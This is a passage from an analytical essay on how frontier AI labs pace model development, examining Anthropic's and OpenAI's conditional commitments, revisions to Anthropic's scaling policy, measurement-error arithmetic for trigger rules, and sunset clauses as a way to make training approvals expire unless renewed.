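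Amodei replies that six weeks is "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News. At that speed, losing six weeks of work means losing about twelve weeks of progress at the previous year's pace, which supports his point. But his critics can use the same estimate to argue that a lab that lost six full weeks out of 26 would still make as much progress in the other 20 as it used to make in 40.

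A short delay can still be useful as practice. Lifland welcomes the 14-day wait partly because a lab that has tried a short wait will know better how to manage a long one. A short wait would also let evaluators check whether staff can get around it.

### Were they commercially convenient?

Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and needed its chips for their second stage of training. In that case, it would be presenting a normal gap in its schedule as a sacrifice. Jacob Young replied that somebody would probably expose such a deception now that Amodei had made the claim so publicly. Anthropic could address the doubt by showing the evaluators what it had planned before the decision and how it has used its chips since. If the chips reserved for pretraining went to other capability research, the delay set Anthropic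 back by much less than six weeks.

Customers have noticed little so far. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and withdrew none of them. Rojas still expects a slower schedule to matter to businesses that plan around new releases, while OpenAI and Google keep updating their models. The paused releases are better evidence of a sacrifice than the pretraining delay, because Anthropic could already have been selling the models it held back.

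Soon after the September essay, two commentators proposed commercial reasons for slowing down. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models might not be the best sales pitch. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepted that safety concerns motivate the labs, but argued that slower progress would also solve several of their business problems. For example, models have improved so quickly that customers haven't learned to use many of their capabilities, and a slower pace would give customers time to catch up.

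Thompson's argument is compatible with an honest motive. If a slowdown is good for business as well as safety, a lab needs less courage to choose it, and outsiders learn less about the lab's values than they would from a slowdown that clearly cost it money. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, while Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing at its own short-term expense, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice.

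Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on 30 November, the day Amodei published the essay, and closed at $106.45. The company had raised $81 billion in its share offering on 19 November, and Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that the shares fell below their offer price of $83 the following week. A single day's price can move for many reasons, and it isn't reliable evidence of why Anthropic chose to delay. But investors who expected the delay to do serious damage would have been selling, so a lab can't assume that they will punish every slowdown.

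They might react very differently to a year-long pause. Competitors could take many of Anthropic's customers in that time, and Anthropic would still owe the money for its chips. The financial explanation fits the fact that labs readily slow down for weeks but resist stopping for longer. Justified persistence also fits, if the problems the labs found really take only weeks to fix.

### Waiting for the others

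The gap between Amodei's two waiting periods is a rough measure of how much competition limits Anthropic's caution. He wants the law to impose 60 to 90 days on everyone but has adopted only 14 days for his own company, as one would expect from a lab that wants to be more cautious than it thinks it can be alone. Mowshowitz found the same attitude in the October filing, in which Anthropic made clear that it would not limit the pace of frontier development on its own, beyond letting in evaluators. In February, the company had already dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

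Another, less flattering explanation for the gap is that a leader who expects a law to fail can ask for 90 days without expecting to have to comply. Amodei would be more convincing if Anthropic promised to adopt the full 90 days as soon as OpenAI and Google did, because they could then test whether he meant it by adopting the period themselves.

OpenAI has proposed something similar. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs adopt "common limits" on their models and promise not to cross each one until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. To illustrate, he published the trend in this measure for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5.

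Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the same trend for Anthropic. Labs rarely share such data. He said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. One is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, so a lab could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable in that stage.

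Two competitors would be unlikely to exchange this information if each only wanted to outrun the other. The exchange is stronger evidence for the collective-action explanation than the calls for coordination are, because each company revealed something it normally keeps secret. It is still far less than an agreement to stop at the same point. If the labs agree on a limit and can check that the others comply, a lab that continued past it could no longer blame its competitors.

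## Conditional commitments written in advance

A conditional commitment is a promise, made in advance, to take a stated action if a stated condition is met. The common limits that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November would be commitments of this kind. A lab could also promise to slow down if its rival fell far enough behind. By the time news arrives that the rival has fallen behind, the lab's leaders will have money, reputations and years of work that depend on interpreting it a particular way. They have less at stake when they write the rule, because they don't yet know whether it will apply.

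A rule written in advance can also make stopping look less like an admission that starting the project was a mistake, because the leader is carrying out an earlier decision. The wish to appear consistent, which normally keeps projects going, then becomes a reason to stop.

A conditional commitment needs six parts. For example, a lab might promise to halve the computing power it spends on research if Chinese labs fall more than nine months behind. The gap in months is the measure, nine months is the threshold, and halving research computing is the action. The lab also has to name a judge, or its own leaders will decide whether the condition holds. It has to set a date for the judgement, because otherwise everyone can wait for better evidence. Finally, breaking the promise has to carry a penalty, such as the loss of money held by an outsider or a public finding of breach.

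### Experiments on preset limits

The experiments on preset limits concern failing business projects, not rivals. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared ways of getting people out of a losing course of action. Participants chose a product to receive extra marketing money, learned that it had done badly, and then decided how to spend additional money. Those who had set minimum targets beforehand, on the understanding that missing them would mean a change of policy, committed less to the failing product. So did those who expected others to judge them on how they made the decision rather than how it turned out.

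Both results fit Staw's account of self-justification. An early target makes failure harder to explain away, and someone who is judged on the process can admit a bad result without losing much. A lab's leaders mostly face the opposite incentive, since customers and shareholders reward results. To use this finding, a board would have to reward its chief executive for applying a rule properly even when the lab loses its lead as a result.

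Spending limits can also make people stop too early. In *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs*, Heath (1995) argued that people set mental budgets for a type of expense and track their spending against them. Once they have used up the budget, they tend to stop, even if continuing would be profitable. Someone who has spent a full $10 million budget may refuse to spend another $1 million that would bring in $3 million. Heath found that people were likely to escalate only when they had set no budget or when the expenses were hard to track.

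A lab could easily track a budget for computing power, but the budget can't replace a rule about the lab's rival. The budget would stop the lab at the same point whether the rival had collapsed or drawn level.

Many companies set a hurdle rate, the minimum expected return a project needs to get funding. *The Effects of Hurdle Rates on the Level of Escalation of Commitment in Capital Budgeting* (Cheng, Schulz and colleagues, 2003) found that a hurdle rate could reduce escalation of commitment. Suppose the hurdle is 15 percent and a half-finished project needs another $4 million, which will return $4.4 million in a year. The return is only 10 percent, so the company should stop, whatever it has already spent.

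A forecast only 5 percent higher would raise the return to 15.5 percent and keep the project going. In Arkes and Blumer's experiment, people with a nearly finished plane rated its chance of success about a fifth higher than people who had not started one. A fixed threshold therefore gives little protection if the people who want to continue also produce the forecast. They may also be able to change the threshold, which is much easier for a company than for a participant in an experiment.

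### A rule with an uncertain measure

Nobody can measure a rival's lag exactly. Suppose that a lab will slow down if it measures its rival as more than 9 months behind, and that measurements scatter around the true gap with a standard deviation of 3 months. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that one measurement triggers the rule is

P = Φ((g − 9) / 3)

where g is the true gap in months and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given number of standard deviations. The lab could also take two independent measurements, and either require both to exceed 9 months or use their average.

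| True gap | One measurement | Both of two | Average of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 84% | 71% | 92% |
| 9 months | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 6 months | 16% | 2.5% | 8% |

Requiring both measurements nearly eliminates false alarms but misses a real 12-month gap 29 percent of the time. Averaging them produces fewer false alarms and misses fewer real gaps than using a single measurement. A lab that most fears slowing down by mistake should require both, and one that most fears racing needlessly should use the average. Either method loses much of its advantage if the two measurements share their errors, as they would if both relied on the same benchmarks.

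The chance of a false alarm grows each time the lab applies the rule. If the true gap is 6 months and the lab makes four independent checks a year, a rule that relies on a single measurement has about a 50 percent chance of being triggered at least once in a year. Requiring two measurements at each check cuts this to about 10 percent.

Who measures the gap can matter as much as the threshold. If the lab's own staff take 3 months off every estimate, perhaps by crediting the rival with models it has not released, the chance of detecting a 12-month gap from one measurement falls from 84 to 50 percent. The standard of proof matters even more. If the lab will act only when it is 95 percent confident that the gap exceeds 9 months, it needs a measurement of about 14 months, and a true gap of 12 months will produce a measurement that high only 26 percent of the time.

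### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It said it would settle the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

OpenAI's clause addresses one premise behind a race, that a rival's success would be worse than the lab's own. If the rival is careful and shares the lab's aims, that premise is false and the lab has no reason to beat the rival. OpenAI saw this early and committed to a demanding response, which would have meant giving up its own bid for AGI.

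The other parts of the rule are weak. The Charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI decides whether a competitor is careful enough, how close it is, and what counts as AGI. It also sets no date for checking whether the condition has been met and no penalty for ignoring it. Its closest thing to a threshold is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but OpenAI offered that only as an example, and forecasters could disagree about whether the odds were 45 or 55 percent.

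In December 2026 OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic, which Karpf considers to be ahead. This does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise, since it could say that Anthropic is not close to AGI, or not careful enough. But it could say the same about almost any competitor at any time. The promise was easiest to make when OpenAI was a non-profit with little to give up. By 2026, its staff and investors would lose a great deal of money if it admitted that a competitor was both close to AGI and careful enough.

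### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made a more detailed promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy was a safety framework, a lab's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards or decisions. It defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with them, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

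Anthropic's pledge depended on the danger from its own models, with an exception for what rivals did. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. If it lowered them, it would acknowledge how dangerous AI had become, including its own, and press the American government to regulate.

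The pledge did change what Anthropic built. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop classifiers that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it deployed in May 2025 as part of ASL-3. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy. He is conceding a point to the other side, since he led the 2026 rewrite and considers the unilateral commitments a mistake, but he is also an Anthropic employee who worked on the safeguards.

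On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the pledge, saying that thresholds had proved ambiguous, that the US government had turned against regulation, and that one company could hardly meet the highest requirements alone. For example, the research organisation RAND considers its own strictest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

A threshold can fail even if nobody cheats, as happened with Anthropic's assessment of biological risk. Its models began passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests does not prove that a model could help somebody make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to investigate this, and the results were ambiguous. By the time such a study finishes, more powerful models are available. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards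 anyway, but found that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking others to do the same.

The pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, because the finding could require very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund list this among the justifications for the change. The same problem arises whenever a rule requires a burdensome action and the people who would bear the burden also judge whether the threshold has been crossed. Having an outsider make that judgment addresses the problem more directly than making the required action less burdensome.

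### The collective-action argument

Anthropic argued mainly that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark Semafor repeated in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

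This is a race rationale, and Anthropic used it to cancel a promise about the danger of its own models. The argument can be correct under the earlier rule, because if a pause hands the lead to a careless competitor, the resulting harm counted in pL may exceed the reduction in R. But Anthropic conceded in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that the situation it described "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the promise and used the exception when a careless competitor appeared.

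Williams and Freund think that would have been worse, because it would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its own models added little to the danger, even if they added a lot. On balance, they prefer an honest change to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. Their objection to the exception is reasonable, but the new policy has a similar weakness. Anthropic can still justify going ahead partly by citing the risks that others create. It must then publish what it knows about its competitors and what it has done to promote regulation, and its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the assessment.

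The larger change is in what Anthropic does when it doesn't know what its competitors are doing. Under the old policy, as Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic started from a high level of protection and could lower it if others fell short. Now it starts from a lower level and will go higher if others do or if it has a clear lead. The two policies lead to roughly the same decision if Anthropic knows that everyone else is careful, or that a careless company is about to overtake it. If it can't tell, the old policy favoured holding back, while the new one favours continuing. This uncertainty will be common because labs keep their best models and much of their safety work secret.

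### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, which it calls a "living document". On this view, readers who took the pledge as permanent had overlooked that right.

Critics reply that Anthropic's staff had described the pledge as much firmer. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. When a critic complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Hubinger now says he was describing the conditions as they stood, not promising that they would never change. Mowshowitz, who quotes both men, argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and made future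 trust and coordination harder.

Karnofsky accepts that people could easily have got the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. But he was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen of who promised what, and of who had made important plans because of such a promise.

The charge is fair when applied to the impression Anthropic gave. A company that benefits from seeming bound by a promise should face some consequence when it turns out not to be, even if the new policy is better. Habryka himself thinks that Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy and that people should hold it accountable for having made the promise. Anthropic deserves credit for announcing the change before a particular model made the old rule inconvenient. Mowshowitz agrees, and considers this much better than quietly breaking the promise later.

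The consequences for Anthropic so far have been mostly criticism and lost trust. It would have faced nothing more if it had kept the pledge on paper and ignored it, which suggests that damage to reputation alone is too weak a penalty for breaking a promise with billions of dollars at stake.

### A promise for a lab in the lead

Anthropic replaced the pledge with three commitments that depend on its competitors. They appear in Appendix A of its policy, most recently *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Of the frontier-lab promises described here, the first of these commitments comes closest to a rule for what to do when the race rationale weakens. The last row of the table covers cases outside all three.

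| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it has promised |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a "highly capable" model, when Anthropic has one or is about to | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all who have such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own models are at least as safe |
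| Strong evidence that one has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| One is close and careless, or the evidence is unclear | No delay, though Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" |

The first commitment applies the idea that a lead gives a lab time to be cautious. A lab that believes its own race rationale should be willing to make this commitment, since it loses little by delaying while no rival is close behind.

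But Anthropic's one promise about being ahead applies only if no competitor is close. Amodei gives an authoritarian rival as a reason not to stop, but even if every Chinese lab closed, Anthropic would owe no delay under this clause because OpenAI and Google would still be competitors.

"Clear evidence" is also a high standard. In the worked example, demanding 95 percent confidence cut the chance of acting on a real 12-month gap from 84 to 26 percent. Anthropic does not give a percentage. It warns that it will often lack the information to know which scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. It names no outside judge and sets no date for checking its lead.

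### The November finding

The policy defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if Anthropic can "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the rate there would otherwise be, and twice the fastest extended rate seen without much help from AI. The second condition also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling and that further acceleration seem likely.

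A doubled rate means two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, which makes models effectively 9 times as large. Because yearly gains multiply, a doubled rate would make models effectively 81 times as large (9 × 9) in a year.

In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company expressed less certainty in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR, the independent evaluator, calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed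 that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

A difference of 0.03 is far too small to settle the question. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July. Outsiders cannot check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said publishing it could accelerate other developers. That may well be true, but it means competition also limits who can judge whether the rule applies.

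On 10 November Anthropic declared, in an amendment to the filing for its share offering, that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement. The company based the finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had written that it did not consider Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

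The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other a trend. Allowing expectations to count is also sensible, because benchmark results lag behind the pace of research and a company that waits for them will act late. Anthropic admitted in its 2 November filing that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. If the July models had crossed the line, the November finding came almost four months late.

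It is less clear whether the finding triggers Appendix A. The appendix refers to a "highly capable" model that Anthropic has developed or "will imminently develop". Anthropic does not consider Mythos 5.2 such a model, but in its 10 November filing it dropped an earlier statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It based its finding partly on future models, and if those are imminent and exceed the threshold, the first half of the condition is met. Zinner points out that Anthropic doesn't specify in the filing which models it means or when it expects them.

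The second half probably isn't met, because Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and Amodei says American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The commitment to match careful competitors probably doesn't apply either, because Anthropic would need strong evidence that every close competitor had contained the danger. On the most natural reading of its policy, Anthropic crossed the most serious threshold without being required to delay.

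Anthropic did take on other duties. The threshold calls for ambitious security research, detailed records of all critical AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports subject to outside review. Anthropic said in November that it was still "evaluating the implications". On 12 November Zinner found nothing newer on the company's policy page than the August risk report, so the July version of the policy was apparently still current.

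Anthropic delayed its next model later that month, but Amodei presented the delay as voluntary and hopes to formalise such steps over time. Johnson reports that Amodei could extend the delay in January, but Anthropic has not published criteria for that decision or named an outside judge.

### Pausing if others do

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, indicated that the company would pause if other developers verifiably did so. This answers the collective-action argument, because a lab that pauses with everyone else does not lose its lead.

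Conditional promises can also leave everyone waiting. If three labs each promise to pause once the other two have paused, all three can continue without breaking their promises. They need a common start date for the pause, or an agreement that takes effect once all three have signed.

A lab that promises to pause if the others verifiably do needs to define "the others." If they include every serious Chinese lab, Beijing can prevent an American pause by refusing inspections. If they include only American companies, the promise is much easier to trigger, but the lab could still argue that pausing would let China get ahead. A lab could promise a short pause if its American competitors stopped and a longer one if Chinese labs did too. "Verifiably" also needs a definition. A pause in pretraining would be easier to check than a halt to all capability research, which a lab can continue on smaller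 groups of chips. Unless these details are settled in advance, each lab can reasonably claim that the others have not done enough.

### Rewriting and the case for flexibility

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Appendix A depends on the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic has repeatedly redefined.

| Version | Threshold for automated research |
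|---|---|
| October 2024 | Added for models that could significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Split in two: full automation of entry-level research work, and a dramatic acceleration |
| February 2026 | One threshold: a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | Reworded to match Anthropic's intention better |
| July 2026 | Not met if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes |

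The July change made the threshold harder to reach in one respect. If progress would have slowed to half its former rate without AI, and AI restored that rate, Anthropic would not count the doubling as meeting the threshold. This is reasonable, because Anthropic wants to detect progress that speeds up further progress. Anthropic still declared the threshold met four months later, which counts against the suspicion that it rewrites its rules only to avoid triggering them.

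An earlier revision looks more convenient. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic decided that its security no longer had to stop theft by several more kinds of insiders. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. The argument may be sound, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a company revised a commitment because it learned something or because it was about to miss its target.

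Karnofsky makes a serious case for flexibility. He argues that nobody in 2023 knew enough to write good rules for 2026, and that a bad rule can force a company to spend heavily on a minor danger or to pause when a pause would do no good. He thinks goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. In February, Anthropic set a goal of becoming at least as good at finding ways around its own classifiers as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined, with a target date of 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the goal as completed on 6 October. The goal was well designed because it had a measure and a date, although Anthropic itself judged whether it had been met.

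However, achievable goals cannot replace a pause rule, because a company that sets only goals it can meet will never have to pause for missing one.

| Promise | Condition | Judge | Date or length | Main cost to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | A careful rival is close to AGI | OpenAI | None | Its own bid for AGI |
| Anthropic's 2023 pledge | Capability outruns safeguards | Anthropic | Until safeguards catch up | Its place in the race |
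| Appendix A, when in the lead | Highly capable model, no competitor close | Anthropic | Until the risk is contained or the lead is gone | Most of its lead |
| Red-teaming goal | None | Anthropic | 1 January 2027 | Staff time |
| 14-day wait | It finishes training a new frontier model | Anthropic | 14 days | Two weeks' use of one model for research |

The labs have made precise promises where they have little to lose, but have been vague about commitments that could make them lose the lead. This is understandable, since a precise promise is risky for a company that is unsure of its future interests. But it means the wording is vaguest in the commitments that a lab is most likely to interpret in its own interest.

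A simple calculation shows when a rigid rule is still worth having. Suppose that the rival's true gap is equally likely to be 6 or 12 months, that the lab should slow down only if it is 12, and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The single-measurement rule is wrong 16 percent of the time. An impartial expert with all the latest information might be wrong only 5 percent of the time, while a biased leader who always continues is wrong half the time. If b is the chance that the person deciding is biased, discretion does worse than the rule when

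0.05 × (1 − b) + 0.5 × b > 0.16

which means that b is above about 24 percent. Where bias is unlikely, the expert should decide. At a lab whose leaders would lose billions of dollars by slowing down, a one-in-four chance of bias doesn't seem high.

A company can also keep some flexibility without being able to cancel a rule the moment it applies. Anthropic's board can approve a change after consulting the trust, and the company only has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect. It could instead promise that changes that weaken a commitment will take effect six months after publication, while changes that strengthen one will apply immediately. Six months is longer than the usual gap between its frontier models, so it could not loosen a rule to suit the next model. For emergencies, it could let a body without a financial stake, such as the trust, waive the delay and publish the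 reason.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to publish a policy framework on the speed of AI development by mid-January 2027. If Anthropic wants to use competition with China as a reason to limit a slowdown, it could state in the framework how far behind China would have to be for that reason to no longer apply, and name an outside body to measure the gap.

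## Approvals that expire unless renewed

A conditional commitment takes effect only when somebody finds that its condition has been met, and leaders who want to keep training have little reason to check. A sunset clause doesn't depend on such a finding, because it ends an approval or law on a set date unless somebody renews it. Supporters then have to win a decision to continue, whereas opponents would otherwise have to win a decision to stop.

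When the first US Congress debated import duties, some members thought the law did not need an expiry date because a later Congress could always repeal it. Elbridge Gerry objected that the president or a single house could block the repeal, as Gersen (2007) recounts in *Temporary Legislation*. Gersen thinks it is almost certainly easier to block a repeal than to pass a new law.

Suppose a board of nine needs six votes to change anything, and four or five directors favour a project. Neither side has six votes, so the project continues if its approval is permanent and ends if the approval expires. With six or more supporters it continues either way, and with three or fewer it ends either way. But if the board decides by simple majority and everyone votes, one side always wins, so the expiry date doesn't affect the result. An expiry date, or sunset clause, should therefore matter most where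 changes are hard to pass, as in Congress, and least where one person decides.

An expiry date can also improve the decision. Gersen argues that by the time an approval comes up for renewal, people know more than when they first gave it, and their alarm about a new danger has had time to fade. If Congress had approved the missile build-up for one year in early 1961, the approval would have come up for renewal after the September estimate showed there was no missile gap.

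However, people may examine an approval less carefully because it is temporary. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) summarises Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel's study of 1,025 bills from the Congress of 2007–2009. About 13 percent of the bills with a time limit, or sunset clause, became law, compared with 5 percent of permanent ones. The two groups may differ in other ways, but Fagan and Bilgel estimated that a sunset clause raised a bill's chance of passing by about 60 percent. A lab's board might likewise approve a risky training run more readily if it could tell itself that the approval was only for six months.

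Underhill and Ayres showed 1,639 American adults proposed laws with or without an expiry date. Expiry dates did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws and more confident that a future Congress would change a law that didn't work. Conservatives did not become more willing to accept liberal laws. Opponents who give way in return for an expiry date are relying on a genuine decision later about whether to renew.

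### How often approvals end

Texas has used sunset clauses on its state agencies since 1977. An agency closes automatically on a set date, usually every 12 years, unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it. The Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews. After these reviews, the state abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright (about 7 percent of reviews) and abolished another 54 (about 9 percent) but transferred or merged their work. The Texas Lottery Commission closed in 2025 because the legislature declined to pass a bill to continue it, but another department now runs the lottery.

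National emergencies expire much sooner, after one year unless the president renews them. Congress set this limit by law after its committees found in the 1970s that the country had been under declared emergencies for over four decades, as Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024) recount in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 emergencies up to 24 June 2026. Presidents ended 32 of them and Congress ended one. Only five appear to have lapsed because nobody renewed them, and in one of those cases a newer emergency already protected the same Russian property. The list records no end for the other 53, including the first, which President Carter declared over Iran in 1979.

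After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created three surveillance powers that would expire unless it renewed them. Two were in the USA PATRIOT Act. The powers let investigators demand "any tangible thing" relevant to an inquiry, follow a suspect who changed phones, and watch a foreign terrorism suspect with no proven link to a group. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists eight extensions between 2005 and 2019. Four were for about three months or less, which suggests that Congress was often postponing a decision. The powers expired on 15 March 2020, and a year later Congress had not revived them.

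| Approval | Who renews it | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Texas agencies, since 1977 | Legislature, after a staff review | 603 reviews, 42 outright abolitions, 54 abolitions with the work moved |
| National emergencies, 1979–2026 | The president alone | 91 declared, 5 apparent lapses, 33 ended by a decision |
| Three surveillance powers, 2001–2020 | Congress and the president | At least 8 extensions, then a lapse |

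Most approvals with an expiry date therefore continue. The counts can't show how many would have ended without an expiry date. Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar whom Gersen quotes, complained in 1982 that sunset laws had removed only trivial regulations that states would probably have repealed anyway. The expiry date did matter for the federal ban on certain assault weapons, which Congress passed for ten years in 1994 and let lapse in 2004, although some members wanted to make it permanent. Its opponents only had to block a new law, whereas a repeal would have had to pass both houses and then be signed by the president or survive a veto.

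### What makes a renewal more than a formality

The president can renew an emergency, whether his own or a predecessor's, by publishing a notice. In *One Emergency After Another*, Diamond (2026) describes how President Trump declared an energy emergency in January 2025 and renewed it a year later without further explanation. The stated problem was an energy shortage, yet the administration was blocking wind projects. Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to end an emergency over the president's veto. The yearly expiry was meant to put the burden on the president, but because renewal takes only a notice, opponents face nearly the same obstacle as they would if the emergency were permanent.

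The Texas Sunset Commission's staff examine each agency before the legislature decides whether to renew it, so legislators have new evidence. They can also do more than close an agency or leave it alone. According to the commission's *Summary of Sunset Legislation 80th Legislature* (2007), the legislature continued 14 agencies that year, abolished one, abolished another but transferred its work, and gave one only two more years while its evaluation continued. Since 2001 the legislature has adopted 80 percent of the commission's recommendations. Many of these change how an agency works, so counting only abolitions understates what the reviews achieve.

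Underhill and Ayres cite a 1990 survey in which Richard Kearney found that 12 states had abandoned reviews like these, for reasons that included cost, heavy lobbying, little public participation and disappointment that so few agencies closed. A lab that reviewed every small experiment would probably abandon its reviews too.

The most important new evidence about the surveillance powers came from Edward Snowden, who in 2013 leaked documents showing that the government was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. Earlier renewals had not exposed this practice to the public, but the next expiry date, in 2015, gave critics a chance to use the leak. The dispute delayed agreement until a day after the powers had expired, and Congress then extended them with new limits.

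Lawmakers will also let an approval lapse only if they can tolerate the consequences. In 2020 the House passed a three-year extension with modest reforms, but lawmakers could not agree on broader ones, according to the digital-rights group EFF. The lapse had limited effects. According to a Justice Department letter to two senators, the law on records and on suspects who switch phones returned to its October 2001 wording, so investigators kept their older, narrower powers. They could also keep using the expired powers in investigations that had already begun. This may have made it easier for Congress to let the deadline pass.

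### An expiry date for large training runs

In the slowdowns of 2026, the restraint had an end date and the training did not. Anthropic's 14-day wait ends by itself, and so would the longer wait in Amodei's proposed law unless an agency extended it. A lab could reverse this by giving its permission to train an end date. Its board might adopt a rule like this one:

1. Any training run above a stated number of arithmetic operations needs an approval, and every approval expires on 31 March or 30 September, whichever comes first.
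2. Directors with no financial stake in the lab vote on renewal, and two-thirds of them must agree.
3. They vote on a written case that first leaves out the race rationale and then states separately what that rationale adds.
4. They may renew for a shorter time, for smaller runs or for a slower schedule.
5. If the approval lapses, large runs stop. The lab can still serve customers, do safety research and train smaller models.

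The two-thirds requirement matters because an expiry date changes little under simple majority voting, as in the board of nine. Changing who votes also matters, because asking the original managers to sign again every six months could strengthen their commitment to the project. Feldman and Wong found that people were more willing to continue a project when continuing required them to act.

The written case would use the quantities from the earlier rule. Its first part would contain estimates of B, the benefits apart from beating the rival, and R, the expected harm. If B is larger than R, the directors can approve the run without considering a race. If B is smaller, the race rationale must cover the difference, R − B. The second part would name the rival and give an estimate of pL, the expected benefit of making the rival's victory less likely. In the table, R is 20 and L is 100.

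| Situation | B | Gap (R − B) | pL | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival close, p = 0.3 | 5 | 15 | 30 | Renew |
| Rival falls back, p = 0.1 | 5 | 15 | 10 | Let it lapse |
| Rival falls back, B revised upwards | 15 | 5 | 10 | Renew only if new evidence supports the revision |
| Large ordinary benefits | 25 | None | Not needed | Renew without the race rationale |

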